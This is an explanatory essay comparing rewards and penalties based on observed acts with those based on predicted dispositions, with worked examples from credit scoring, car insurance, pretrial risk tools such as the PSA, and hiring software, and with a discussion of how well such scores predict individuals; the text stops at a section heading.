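# Rewarding and Penalising People by Predicted Disposition Instead of Observed Action in Algorithmic Systems

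## What separates rewarding an act from rewarding a predicted disposition?

Lenders, insurers, employers and courts often decide how to treat people by estimating what those people will do. A lender estimates whether an applicant will repay, an insurer whether a driver will crash, and a judge whether a defendant will return for trial. In many of these decisions, a statistical model now makes the estimate by comparing the person with records of earlier people. The person then receives a benefit, such as a cheap loan, or a burden, such as weeks in jail before trial, partly because of predicted conduct. Paying, fining or praising people for what they have already done is a different practice, though both often start from the same fact about a person.

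A cardholder misses one payment, and the card issuer charges a late fee. A year later, the same person applies for a car loan, and the lender sees the missed payment on the credit record and asks for a higher interest rate. The fee is a response to an *observed action*, something the person has done and the issuer can verify. The higher rate is a response to what the missed payment suggests about the person's *disposition*, a standing tendency to act in a certain way, such as paying late or not at all. The car lender lost nothing from the missed card payment and uses it only as evidence of how the person might repay the new loan.

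### Two tests

One way to tell a response to an act from a response to a predicted disposition, which we can call the prediction test, is to check whether the treatment would still make sense if the act stopped predicting anything. Suppose people who had missed a payment went on to repay exactly as often as everybody else. The late fee would still make sense, because the card issuer would still have had to chase the money, but the higher loan rate would not.

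The revision test looks at what happens later: would the decision-maker revise the treatment if the predicted outcome never came? If the borrower pays on time for the next five years, nobody refunds the late fee, because the payment was still late. The loan rate is another matter. Its only ground was a forecast, and five years of prompt payment are evidence against that forecast. (One good outcome doesn't prove a forecast wrong. Somebody with a one in five chance of defaulting will most likely repay. Revising means updating the estimate for the future, which is a weaker thing than admitting a mistake.)

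US credit card law contains something close to both tests. The Federal Reserve Board's *Truth in Lending* (2010), which implemented a 2009 statute, required penalty fees to be proportional to the violation and, separately, required issuers to re-examine raised interest rates at least every six months. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.52 Limitations on fees*, an issuer that bases its late fee on costs may count what it spends on collecting late payments, but not its losses from default or the cost of identifying which customers with clean accounts are likely to break the terms in future. In one worked example, a million late payments that cost $26 million to deal with justify a fee of $26. The separation isn't complete, since the issuer may also include the cost of preventing further violations for a reasonable period after the first one.

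Interest rates are not fees under that definition and are treated differently. The CFPB's *§ 1026.59 Reevaluation of rate increases* describes a cardholder whose rate on new purchases rises from 15.99% to 23.99% after a payment five days late, and who then pays on time for six months. The issuer does not have to restore the old rate, but its review must consider any reduction in credit risk that the on-time payments show. This is roughly how a price based on a forecast should work. In another CFPB example, a payment three days late on a newly opened account does not permit such an increase.

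The revision test can mislead, because institutions often fail to revise forecasts that they ought to revise. A person whom every lender refuses never gets the chance to repay, and a defendant in jail cannot show that they would have come to court. *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, and the Future of Criminal Justice* (2026) uses the phrase "technological hard heart" for a system that keeps reproducing a judgment about someone's past with no mechanism for reconsidering it. Under the revision test, such a system appears to respond to an act. The prediction test correctly identifies it as responding to a predicted disposition, since nobody would keep the system if past conduct stopped predicting anything. The prediction test is therefore the better guide to why a decision-maker treats someone as it does, while the revision test shows whether the decision-maker treats its forecast as something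 new evidence could change.

Some treatments are based on both an act and a predicted disposition. A repeat burglar may get a long sentence partly as punishment for the latest burglary and partly to prevent likely future ones. In these cases, the prediction test is more useful as a measure of how much of the treatment would remain without the prediction.

*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) distinguishes predictive algorithms, which forecast future crimes, from diagnostic ones, which identify crimes that have already happened or are under way. A speed camera that reads number plates is diagnostic, however sophisticated its image recognition. *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom* uses a similar distinction for legal evidence, taken from the legal scholar Uviller. Trace evidence is what a past event leaves behind, such as a fingerprint, while predictive evidence is an event or trait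 used to infer its likely repetition. The missed payment on the credit record can serve as trace or predictive evidence, depending on who reads the record and why.

### From the speeding fine to the family history

Most real treatments fall somewhere between responding to an act and responding to a predicted disposition. A speeding fine is at the act end. A camera recorded the driver breaking the limit, and the fine would stand even if speeding today did not predict speeding tomorrow. Legislatures hope fines will deter speeding, but deterrence doesn't require a forecast about this particular driver.

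A no-claims discount, the reduction that motor insurers give for each year without a claim, is closer to rewarding a predicted disposition than an act. Insurers offer it mainly because drivers with claim-free years tend to claim less in future, although it depends on the driver's own history and feels like a reward for careful driving. If that correlation vanished, most of the discount would probably disappear too. The remainder would reflect what the insurer gains by giving customers a reason to drive carefully or to pay for small scrapes themselves.

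Insurers also offer lower prices to drivers who install a "black box" that records how they drive. These prices still depend partly on other drivers. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* explains that an insurer can use one driver's data only by comparing it with data from drivers whose records it already has. The same chapter gives the hypothetical example of a highly skilled driver who pays extra for a bright red sports car because other owners of such cars crash more often. More detail about the driver's skill would put that person in a better comparison group, but the insurer would still need one.

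The young driver's premium is not a response to anything the driver has done. An eighteen-year-old who has never driven badly pays more because other eighteen-year-olds have crashed. The surcharge would lose its basis if age stopped predicting accidents, but the driver cannot change their age. People can in principle change their postcode by moving house, though the chapter points out that one loan applicant may be well placed to move to a better-scoring neighbourhood while another cannot. They have even less control over their family background. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, reports that the factors which can raise an offender's predicted risk of reoffending include the criminality of relatives, parental neglect and experiences of domestic violence.

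A personality score is harder to place on the range. An employer gives applicants a questionnaire and infers from the answers how conscientious they are. The score is meant to measure disposition more directly than anything else on the range, yet it uses almost no conduct, because ticking a box is barely an act and few people chose their temperament. It probably belongs near the young driver's premium, although applicants can slant their answers, unlike their date of birth.

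People don't always have full control over the acts on their record. Somebody may miss payments because their spouse has died, and laws in many US states limit how far car insurers can count such "extraordinary life circumstances" against a customer. So although people should be judged on their "actual behaviour" under the European Union's AI Act, that phrase clearly rules out only cases such as judging them by their relatives' crimes, and many cases between that and a freely chosen act are open to argument.

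### Why decision-makers predict at all

The decision has to come before the conduct that matters. A bank lends money before the borrower repays any of it, an employer hires before seeing the work, and a judge must release or detain a defendant before the trial. In *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation*, Morgenstern and Roth (2021) describe the general problem: the decision-maker cares about qualities that are not directly observable, such as creditworthiness, and has to predict them from attributes that can be observed.

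A lender that refused to predict would have to offer everyone the same terms, lend to nobody, or ask for security. Security shifts part of the decision back onto the act, because the borrower loses the deposit only by failing to pay, but it shuts out people with no savings. Prediction is also much older than machine learning. US parole boards were consulting tables of rearrest rates by the 1930s, and people inferred character from past behaviour long before that. Even *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, and the Future of Criminal Justice*, which raises concerns about permanent records, says that ignoring all past behaviour would be neither rational nor responsible where someone has a recent pattern of serious offending.

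### One hundred borrowers

Suppose a hundred people apply for the same loan. A model gives each of them a *score*, a number that ranks people or estimates the chance of a future outcome. Here the score is the estimated chance of default. (In consumer credit scores, by contrast, higher numbers usually mean safer borrowers.) The lender refuses anyone whose score is 50% or more.

| Score (estimated chance of default) | Borrowers | Would default | Would repay | Decision |
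|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 2 | 38 | Lend |
| 20% | 40 | 8 | 32 | Lend |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 | Refuse |
| All | 100 | 20 | 80 | |

"Default" must mean something that a computer can find in a record, such as falling ninety days behind within two years. This recorded outcome, the *target*, may differ from what the decision-maker cares about. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a critique of such systems, lists the targets of several. COMPAS, a risk tool for US courts, is meant to predict "pretrial risk", but its target is re-arrest within two years or failure to appear in court. A health system's model of medical risk uses healthcare costs as its target. The difference can matter a great deal. As Morgenstern and Roth point out, if police are more likely to stop Black people than white people, other things being equal, a model that learns from arrests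 will make Black people look riskier than one that could learn from actual crimes.

The *base rate* is the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs, and in the table it is 20%. The *threshold* is the score at which the decision changes, here 50%. The *false positive rate* is the share flagged as high risk among people who would not have the bad outcome. Eighty of these borrowers would repay and the lender refuses ten of them, which gives 10/80, or 12.5%. People often confuse this with the share of refusals that are mistaken, which is much higher: of the twenty people refused, ten would have repaid, so half the refusals are errors. (A "positive" here is always a prediction of the bad outcome. Some authors, when the decision hands out something good, count the wrongly refused applicant as a false negative instead.)

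Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the lender refuses everyone at 20% or above, it avoids eighteen of the twenty defaults instead of ten, but it turns away 42 people who would have repaid, and the false positive rate rises to 52.5%. The right threshold can't be determined from the model alone, because it depends on how much harm each error does. If a default loses the lender four times what a good loan earns, lending breaks even at a default risk of exactly 20%, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. A court has no similarly clear ratio for weighing a night in jail against a missed hearing.

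The scores in the table are *calibrated*, meaning that in each row, the share of people who default matches the score. For example, 20% of the people with a score of 20% default. Calibration is useful, but a model can have it without helping the lender decide whom to refuse. A model that gave all hundred applicants a score of 20% would be perfectly calibrated.

The table also includes information that no real lender has. A lender cannot observe whether the twenty people it refused would have repaid, so it learns about its mistaken approvals but not its mistaken refusals. This is one reason forecasts so often go without the revision they need.

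### Disposition, risk, character and desert

The score estimates the chance of an outcome, which depends on circumstances as well as on the person. A scrupulous borrower whose employer is about to close is a poor credit risk. A driver who lives beside a badly designed junction may be more likely to crash, through no fault in their driving. The phrase "predicted disposition" therefore often overstates what the score measures. To conclude that a person is unreliable, the decision-maker needs evidence beyond the score.

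Character is narrower than disposition, at least in ordinary moral talk. Two people may have the same tendency to pay on time, one out of honesty and the other because of an automatic bank payment set up years ago. A lender has no reason to care about the difference, but it would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust them with a secret.

The philosopher David Hume thought that even our response to an act is really a response to a disposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Free Will*, he held that actions are "temporary and perishing", and that we praise or blame a person for an action only as a sign of something durable in the mind that produced it. He also denied that voluntary action is the only basis for judging someone's virtues and vices, so a follower of Hume should be less troubled than most people by judging people on their traits.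 But blaming someone for a trait still differs from penalising them for what it predicts. If a dying man reveals a lifelong malice, we may blame him for it even though he will never act on it again. An insurer would have no reason to penalise him, because the malice no longer predicts anything he will do.

People deserve things because of some feature of theirs, which philosophers call the desert base. Good coursework, for example, is the desert base for a high grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* describes two disputed principles that bear on prediction. Under the Responsibility Principle, people can deserve something only on a basis for which they are responsible, which would rule out age or parental neglect as bases. One objection is that diners poisoned by a careless restaurant seem to deserve compensation, although they are not responsible for the harm. Under the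 Temporality Principle, people must already have the desert base when they begin to deserve something, so nobody deserves punishment for a crime before committing it. Critics reply that a future offender already has the property of being someone who will offend. Most philosophers who discuss the matter still accept the principle.

The late payer may well deserve the $26 fee, but it would be odd to say that the eighteen-year-old deserves the high premium. The insurer doesn't need to claim that, because it justifies the premium by expected cost. Courts have more difficulty separating desert from risk, since they may have to consider both in one hearing. In *Character Retribution as a Brake on Risk-Driven Criminal Justice*, Dagan and Dancig-Rosenberg find that American and Israeli courts weigh risk, just desert and character separately in sentencing and parole, and suggest that attention to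 character can restrain excessive punishment. A prisoner may have served the time the crime deserved and changed a good deal since, yet still have a high risk score because of a long record and a young age at first arrest.

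## How do credit, insurance, bail and hiring systems score people?

To estimate risks such as loan default for lenders, insurers or courts, developers collect past cases whose outcomes they know, look at what was on file beforehand, and give the most weight to the facts that best separated the good outcomes from the bad. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes this from two other kinds of automation, in which software applies rules that people wrote by hand or imitates judgments that people made in the past. Hiring software does all three, which is partly why it is harder to describe than credit, insurance and bail systems.

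### Credit

Lenders used to judge applicants' character. In 1841 the New York merchant Lewis Tappan founded an agency whose correspondents reported on shopkeepers' drinking and general reputation as well as their debts. When a congressional committee asked the banker J. P. Morgan in 1912 whether credit rested mainly on money or property, he answered that character came first. Judging character required someone who knew the applicant, directly or through someone else, and it left a lot of room for prejudice.

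From the 1940s, researchers compared loans that had gone well with loans that had gone badly and turned the differences into points. Bill Fair and Earl Isaac founded a company to sell such scorecards in 1956. In 1989 that company, now called FICO, introduced the general-purpose US credit score that still carries its name. The score is calculated from the applicant's credit report. FICO says payment history makes up about 35% of the score, the amounts owed 30%, the length of the credit history 15%, and new credit and the mix of loan types 10% each. Income isn't included, though lenders usually ask about it separately. The score estimates how likely the applicant is to fall ninety days or more behind on a payment within the next two years. Lenders use it to decide whether to approve a loan, how much to lend and at what interest rate.

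A scorecard assigns points to facts about an applicant, and the lender chooses what odds of repayment each total represents. For example, a lender might set 600 points to mean odds of 30 to 1, so that thirty borrowers repay for each one who defaults, and have every additional 20 points double the odds. A score of 620 then means 60 to 1, and 640 means 120 to 1.

Points add up while odds multiply, so the conversion needs a logarithm. Datrics' *Scorecard*, the documentation for a commercial scoring product, sets out the usual formula. The lender divides the number of points that double the odds by the natural logarithm of 2, which here gives 20 / 0.693 = 28.85. It then finds the constant that makes 600 come out at 30 to 1, which is 600 − 28.85 × ln 30, or about 501.9. The whole scale follows:

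score = 501.9 + 28.85 × ln(odds of repaying)

| Score | Odds of repaying | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 560 | 7.5 to 1 | 11.8% |
| 580 | 15 to 1 | 6.3% |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 3.2% |
| 620 | 60 to 1 | 1.6% |
| 640 | 120 to 1 | 0.8% |

In this table, a 20-point increase in score corresponds to a drop in default risk of more than five percentage points at the bottom (560 to 580) but less than one at the top (620 to 640). The three groups of borrowers in the earlier example, with default risks of 5%, 20% and 50%, would score about 587, 542 and 502. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan breaks even at a 20% default risk, so it would set its threshold at 542.

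The points for each fact come from comparing earlier borrowers who repaid with those who defaulted. Suppose 80% of those who repaid had missed no payments in the previous two years, compared with 40% of those who defaulted. A clean record was twice as common among the repayers, so it doubles the odds of repayment and adds 20 points. The other 20% of repayers and 60% of defaulters had missed at least one payment, so a missed payment divides the odds by three and subtracts about 32 points. An applicant with a clean record and 640 points who then misses a payment loses the 20 points and another 32. The new score is 588, which means odds of 20 to 1 instead of 120 to 1.

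This simple version would count some evidence twice. People who miss payments also tend to have high card balances, and a scorecard that penalised both in full would exaggerate the risk. Developers deal with this by fitting a logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a yes-or-no outcome from several facts at once. They then multiply the points for each fact by its weight in the regression.

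What a score of 600 means depends on the scale. In Datrics' own example, 600 stands for odds of 50 to 1, so a borrower at 30 to 1 would score 585 on that scale and 600 on our lender's, with the same likelihood of repaying. MathWorks' *formatpoints*, the documentation for another scoring tool, describes the conversion as putting scores in a range that people find more meaningful.

Many lenders now use machine-learning models instead of, or alongside, a points-based scorecard. A common type builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. Such a model can pick up combinations of facts that a simple scorecard misses. For example, a high card balance might matter much less for someone with twenty years of prompt payment than for someone who opened their first account a few months ago. Some lenders also estimate the chance of default month by month,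 because a borrower who defaults in year four has already paid three years of interest.

Lenders still usually convert the model's output to a three-digit number, because they have spent years setting thresholds and prices based on their old scores. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025) describes the common method, which converts the output to log odds and then to points along a straight line, often rounded to whole numbers. The paper proposes fitting a cubic curve instead, so that a new score better matches both the range and the odds of an existing one. An applicant therefore can't tell from a score of 640 whether it came from a scorecard that adds a dozen numbers or a model that combines a thousand decision trees.

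These models have reached ordinary mortgages. In July 2025, the US regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American home loans, announced that lenders selling to them could use VantageScore 4.0. Its developers built it partly with machine learning, and it factors in whether a borrower's balances have been rising or falling.

### Car insurance

The Federal Trade Commission's 2007 report to Congress, *Credit-Based Insurance Scores*, gives an example of how insurers calculate expected cost: a driver with a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss has an expected loss of $100. An insurer with 100,000 such drivers has little idea which of them will crash, but it can predict the number of crashes fairly well. It can therefore charge each driver the expected loss of people like them, plus something for expenses and profit.

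Insurers score drivers by grouping them with similar people, traditionally using factors such as age, sex, marital status, home address and driving history. They usually first assign an applicant to a pool with a base price (underwriting), then adjust that price up or down (rating). According to the R Street Institute's *Determining Auto and Homeowner Insurance Prices*, most insurers calculate prices with generalised linear models, a family of regressions that became common in the 1990s and can handle many factors together.

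A typical model of this kind multiplies a base premium by each factor. Suppose a driver's base premium is $800 and the factors are 1.2 for the address, 0.9 for a clean driving record and 1.5 for a poor credit history. The premium is 800 × 1.2 × 0.9 × 1.5, or $1,296. With a neutral credit factor of 1, the same driver would pay $864.

Credit history affects the premiums of most Americans who buy car insurance. FICO introduced a credit-based insurance score for home policies in 1993 and one for cars in 1995. These scores use much the same inputs as lending scores: late payments, bankruptcies, how close the person is to their credit limits, recent applications for credit, and the age and type of their accounts. Insurers use them to estimate claims, not to predict whether the customer will keep paying the premiums.

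To build the score, developers take a sample of old policies, look up what each customer's credit report contained when the policy began, and fit a model to the losses that followed. The most common target is the loss ratio, which is the claims the insurer paid divided by the premiums it received. Dividing by premiums is meant to avoid charging twice for the same risk. If young drivers cost twice as much as others and already pay twice as much, their loss ratio is ordinary, so it gives no basis for penalising them again through their short credit histories.

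Credit history predicts car insurance claims. The Federal Trade Commission studied policies from five insurers, which together had 27% of the US market, and divided drivers into ten equal groups by score. For damage to other people's property, the insurers paid out nearly twice as much on the lowest-scoring tenth as on the highest. After the Commission accounted for age, driving history and other standard factors, the ratio was still 1.7. Low scorers generally made more claims of about the usual size, but their claims under comprehensive cover, which pays for theft and vandalism, were also larger. The Commission suggested that people with low scores may be more likely to have their cars stolen, which would mean that the score partly predicts what thieves do.

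But even a low score does little to predict whether a particular driver will make a claim in a given year. Drivers in the lowest-scoring tenth made 12 collision claims a year for every hundred insured cars, so the great majority of these high-risk drivers made none.

Nobody has established why a late card payment should be related to crashing. People who are careful with money may also be careful on the road. Another possibility is that people who are short of money may put off replacing worn brakes, or claim for a dent that a richer driver would pay for out of savings. In that last case, the low scorer may drive as well as anyone, and the insurer is measuring a lack of savings. The Commission considered several explanations and concluded that it didn't have enough evidence to choose between them.

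Insurers adopted the scores anyway, because a correlation that predicts risk gives them a competitive advantage even if no one can explain it. In the early 1990s the insurer Progressive used better risk prediction to find safe drivers whom its rivals were overcharging, and won some of them over with lower prices. Rivals that ignored the new methods risked being left with customers who cost more than they paid, so other insurers developed scores too. By 2007 the fifteen largest US car insurers all used credit-based ones.

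FICO estimates that about 95% of car insurers and 85% of home insurers use credit-based insurance scores in states that allow them, according to *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2026), by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts don't let car insurers use credit information at all. Other states restrict particular inputs. NAIC's *Use of Credit Reports/Scoring in Underwriting* (2025) records that Arizona insurers may not hold a missing credit history or medical debt against a customer.

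Drivers with clean records can pay twice as much for car insurance because of how they handle debt. The Consumer Federation of America (2023), a consumer group, found that they paid an average of $470 a year with excellent credit, $701 with fair credit and $1,012 with poor credit. NerdWallet's *What to Know About a Credit-Based Insurance Score* put the difference between good and poor credit at 67% in August 2026, and noted that poor credit can sometimes raise a premium more than a recent conviction for drunk driving. The 2023 gap is wider than the 1.7 ratio in the Federal Trade Commission's claims data, but the two studies used different years and credit bands, so the comparison doesn't show that insurers overcharge.

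The Consumer Federation of America's *Home Insurers Care More About Consumers’ Credit Score than Disaster Risk* (2025) reports a similar pattern in home insurance, where a typical homeowner with a low credit score pays nearly $2,000 a year more than an otherwise identical neighbour with a high one.

It is less clear how far insurers have moved from regression to newer methods. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) summarises a series of NAIC surveys. Of the 193 car insurers that answered in 2021, 40% were using, planning or exploring AI for rating and 31% for underwriting. Among 194 home insurers in 2023, the figures were 46% and 62%. These numbers combine companies that already relied on a model with those only trying out a prototype, and the car figures are now five years old.

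### Bail

Courts in many parts of the United States use points systems to help decide what happens to a defendant before trial. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the best documented of these, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). According to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which helps courts use the tool, researchers built it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions. The PSA's formula is public, unlike the one behind COMPAS.

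The PSA produces three scores, which estimate the chances that a released defendant will fail to appear in court, be arrested for a new offence, and be arrested for a new violent offence. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the points for each of the nine factors. The following table combines them and puts two of the factors, misdemeanour and felony convictions, in one row.

| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
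|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | – | 2 if 22 or younger | 1 if 20 or younger and the current charge is violent |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour or felony conviction | 1 for any | 1 for each type | 1 for any |
| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
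| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The first two totals are then converted to scales from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. Four or more points in the last column produce a "violence flag". The sums are simple enough to do on paper, but APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits scoring by hand, to avoid mistakes. It also forbids courts to merge the three scores into one.

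Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old for shoplifting. The person already has a pending theft charge, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed hearing from last year. For failure to appear, they get one point for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the missed hearing, and the total of four converts to a 4 on the scale. For new arrest, they get two points for their age, three for the pending charge and one each for the conviction and the missed hearing, and the total of seven converts to a 5. Their two points in the violent column are too few for a flag.

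The predicted outcomes are broader than their names suggest. A defendant who misses a hearing and gets a warrant counts as failing to appear, whether they left the state or wrote down the wrong date. "New arrest" includes a summons as well as an arrest, and the charge may not lead to a conviction.

Each court system writes its own matrix to turn a pair of scores into recommended conditions of release, and the matrices differ. In the Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026), the 22-year-old's scores lead to Release Level 2, which means court reminders and a check-in at least once a month. Under the New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), the same scores lead to the third monitoring level, with a phone call and a face-to-face meeting every other week. If this person had committed the theft a day after turning 23,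 they would lose two points and drop to a 4 for new arrest. New Jersey's recommendation would then fall to one call and one meeting a month, while Montana's would stay the same.

High scores in New Jersey can also lead to detention, a much heavier burden. A 6 on either scale leads to a preliminary recommendation of "No Release Recommended", which becomes final if the charge is serious enough for detention to be lawful. (Some charges, such as murder, lead to that recommendation whatever the scores are.) APPR, which promotes the PSA, opposes this use. Its *Promoting Success* says the matrix should never include detention, and its *Responsible Use of the PSA* points out that courts may detain someone only where no conditions of release would give reasonable assurance against flight or serious crime. A risk score can't show that no conditions would be enough, because it estimates how people behave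 after release without testing whether reminders or closer supervision would have worked.

Montana's courts report that, in cases closed from 2023 to 2025, 49% of defendants who scored 6, the highest risk score, for failure to appear had no warrant for missing court. Of those who scored 6 for new arrest, 46% were not arrested again. Defendants in New Jersey may behave differently.

In every jurisdiction the judge makes the final decision, usually after considering other information about the case and the defendant's job, housing and family. The UNM Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* advises against substituting the PSA for case-by-case judgment.

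Four states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) use the PSA statewide, as do the counties that contain Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston. APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists new counties in California, North Carolina and South Dakota as recently as 2026, and courts carry out hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. Other jurisdictions have their own tools. *National Landscape*, a survey from about 2019, found pretrial tools in at least one county in almost every state. *Jurisdictional resource factors influencing adoption and implementation of the public safety assessment* (Grodensky, Comfort and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of pretrial tools as still growing.

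### Hiring

Hiring has no equivalent of the PSA's points table. Vendors mostly keep their formulas private, and employers in most places don't have to publish which tools they use, so it is hard to know how many applicants each kind of tool scores. The benefit at stake is usually a place on a shortlist. If a thousand people apply and the recruiter reads only the top fifty CVs, the ranking in effect rejects the other 950.

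Some hiring software makes no real prediction about applicants. For example, an employer requires nurses to have a licence, and a program rejects every applicant who lacks one.

Older CV-ranking programs counted the words that a CV shared with the job advert. Newer ones use a language model to turn both texts into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program then ranks applicants by how close their numbers are to the advert's, so "ran a night ward" can match "nursing leadership" even though the phrases share no words. The calculation doesn't measure how well anyone did the job.

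Other ranking tools do learn from outcomes, and the choice of outcome matters. If a model learns from recruiters' past interview invitations, it can only reproduce their preferences, including their mistakes. Supervisors' ratings, or records of who was still employed after a year, are closer to what the employer cares about. But employers, like lenders, never find out how the people they rejected would have done.

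Game-based tests measure applicants more directly. The company pymetrics, which the hiring-software firm Harver bought in 2022, adapted exercises from psychology laboratories. In one, the player pumps up a balloon and earns a little money with each pump, but loses the money if the balloon bursts before they collect it. The number of pumps serves as a measure of appetite for risk. The employer had some of its successful staff play the games, and a model searched for patterns that distinguished their play from other people's. Applicants scored well if they played like the successful staff. The number of pumps that scored well could vary by job, since a firm's best traders might pump more than average and its best auditors less.

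Another group of tools estimates personality from material the applicant produces for some other purpose, such as a written answer or a video interview. Developers collect such material from people who have also filled in a personality questionnaire, then train a model to predict the questionnaire results from features of the material. The questionnaire usually measures the "Big Five" traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The features may include word choice and sentence length in text, pitch, speed and pauses in speech, and facial expressions in video. The model can then estimate an applicant's conscientiousness, for example, without the applicant answering any questions about it. Some developers train the model on observers' ratings instead, so it predicts how conscientious the applicant seems to others.

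Inferring personality from someone's writing, and then job performance from personality, loses information at each step. Suppose the estimate from the writing has a correlation of 0.4 with the person's questionnaire result (1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none), and the questionnaire result has a correlation of 0.2 with job performance. If the writing contains no other clue to performance, the estimate's correlation with performance is only 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. An estimate that measures personality reasonably well can therefore be almost useless for choosing staff.

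Faces are the most doubtful input, because a video model's scores can change with lighting, glasses or the bookshelf behind the applicant. HireVue, one of the largest video-interview companies, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces after finding that they added little to its analysis of applicants' words, which it continued to score.

The newest method needs no training data from the employer. A recruiter gives a general-purpose language model the job description and a CV, and asks for a mark out of ten with reasons. Such a model can also conduct the interview, by chat or in a synthetic voice, and mark the transcript against a list of criteria. Its developers trained it to continue text and then to give answers that people rated highly. Unless somebody has trained it further, it has not learned from the careers of people whom this or any other employer hired. Unlike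 a credit-scoring model, it has therefore not been trained to predict a particular outcome for the people it scores.

The language model's mark may still be sensible, as a well-read stranger's opinion of a CV may be. But the employer has no reason to assume that applicants with an 8 succeed more often than applicants with a 6 until it checks their results. Nor does a 7 correspond to particular odds, as a 600 on our scorecard corresponds to 30 to 1. In this respect, screening by language model is closer to the old banker's judgment of character than to the statistics that replaced it.

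### How much of each score comes from the person's own acts

The weights in all of these scores come from other people's conduct, as they do in the young driver's premium. The scores differ more in their inputs, which are the facts about the person being scored.

Even there, some of what counts as a person's "own acts" is doubtful. In the PSA's new-arrest score, only six of the thirteen possible points come from convictions and missed court dates. Two come from age. Three come from a pending charge, which is an accusation no court has yet decided, and two come from an earlier sentence to incarceration, which depends on the judge as well as the crime. A credit report can likewise include a joint account on which the person's spouse missed the payments.

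| Score | The person's own acts | Traits and circumstances | Other people's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Nearly all of it: payments, borrowing, applications for credit | Youth, through a short credit history | A partner's payments on a joint account |
| Credit-based insurance score | The same acts, though none of them is driving | Possibly a lack of savings | Possibly car thieves, through theft claims |
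| Whole car premium | Driving record, past claims, choice of car | Age, sex, marital status, address | Crashes and thefts in the neighbourhood |
| PSA, failure to appear | 6 of 7 points: convictions and missed court dates | None | 1 point for a pending charge, which depends on police and prosecutors |
| PSA, new arrest | 6 of 13 points: convictions and missed court dates | 2 points for age | 5 points for a pending charge or an earlier sentence, which partly depend on officials |
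| CV ranking | Work and study, as the applicant describes them | Writing style, access to good schools | Past recruiters' choices, where the model learned from them |
| Game-based test | A few minutes of play | Appetite for risk, attention, reaction speed | The play of the employer's successful staff |
| Personality from text, voice or face | Very little | Nearly all of it, including accent and appearance | Observers' impressions, where developers trained on them |
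| Language-model screening | Work and study, as the applicant describes them | Whatever else the wording suggests | The writers of the training text and the people who rated the model's answers |

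## How well do the scores predict what individuals will do?

Credit, bail and hiring scores usually rank people better than chance, but they leave a lot of uncertainty about any one person. Researchers measure the ranking with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". For a loan model, the AUC is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

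The hundred borrowers in the earlier example include 20 who would default and 80 who would repay, which makes 1,600 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. The defaulter has the higher estimated risk in 1,004 pairs, and the two tie in 432. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (1,004 + 216) / 1,600, or 0.76. Most bail tools have a somewhat lower AUC.

### What an AUC of 0.7 means for one person

An AUC of 0.7 means that if we randomly pick one defendant who will miss court and one who will attend, the one who will miss court has the higher risk score 70% of the time. People often misread it as meaning that the score is right 70% of the time. A judge deciding about a single defendant needs to know how likely that person is to turn up, which also depends on how common missed hearings are.

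In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) uses the likelihood ratio to address this question. The ratio is the share of people with the outcome whom a tool flags, divided by the share of people without the outcome whom it flags. Our lender refuses half of the future defaulters and 12.5% of the future repayers, so its ratio is 4. A flag multiplies the odds of the outcome by this ratio. The odds of default are 1 to 4 among all applicants, so they are even among those the lender refuses, and half of the people refused would have repaid.

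With the same ratio, far fewer flags are correct when the outcome is rare.

| Base rate | Flags that are correct if the ratio is 4 | Ratio needed for half the flags to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 1 |
| 20% | 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 31% | 9 |
| 3% | 11% | 32 |

Pollanen estimates that 2% to 5% of defendants in most US jurisdictions are rearrested for violence before trial, and that existing tools have ratios between about 2 and 6. Recalibrating a tool doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the percentages attached to the scores but not the order in which people are ranked.

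Pollanen's benchmark, that half of all flags should be correct, comes from the "more likely than not" standard of proof, and bail law doesn't require it. An 11% risk is still more than three times the average, which might justify an extra phone call before a hearing. But if a court jailed everyone with such a flag, about eight in nine of them would not have been arrested for violence if released.

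### Recidivism, default and job performance

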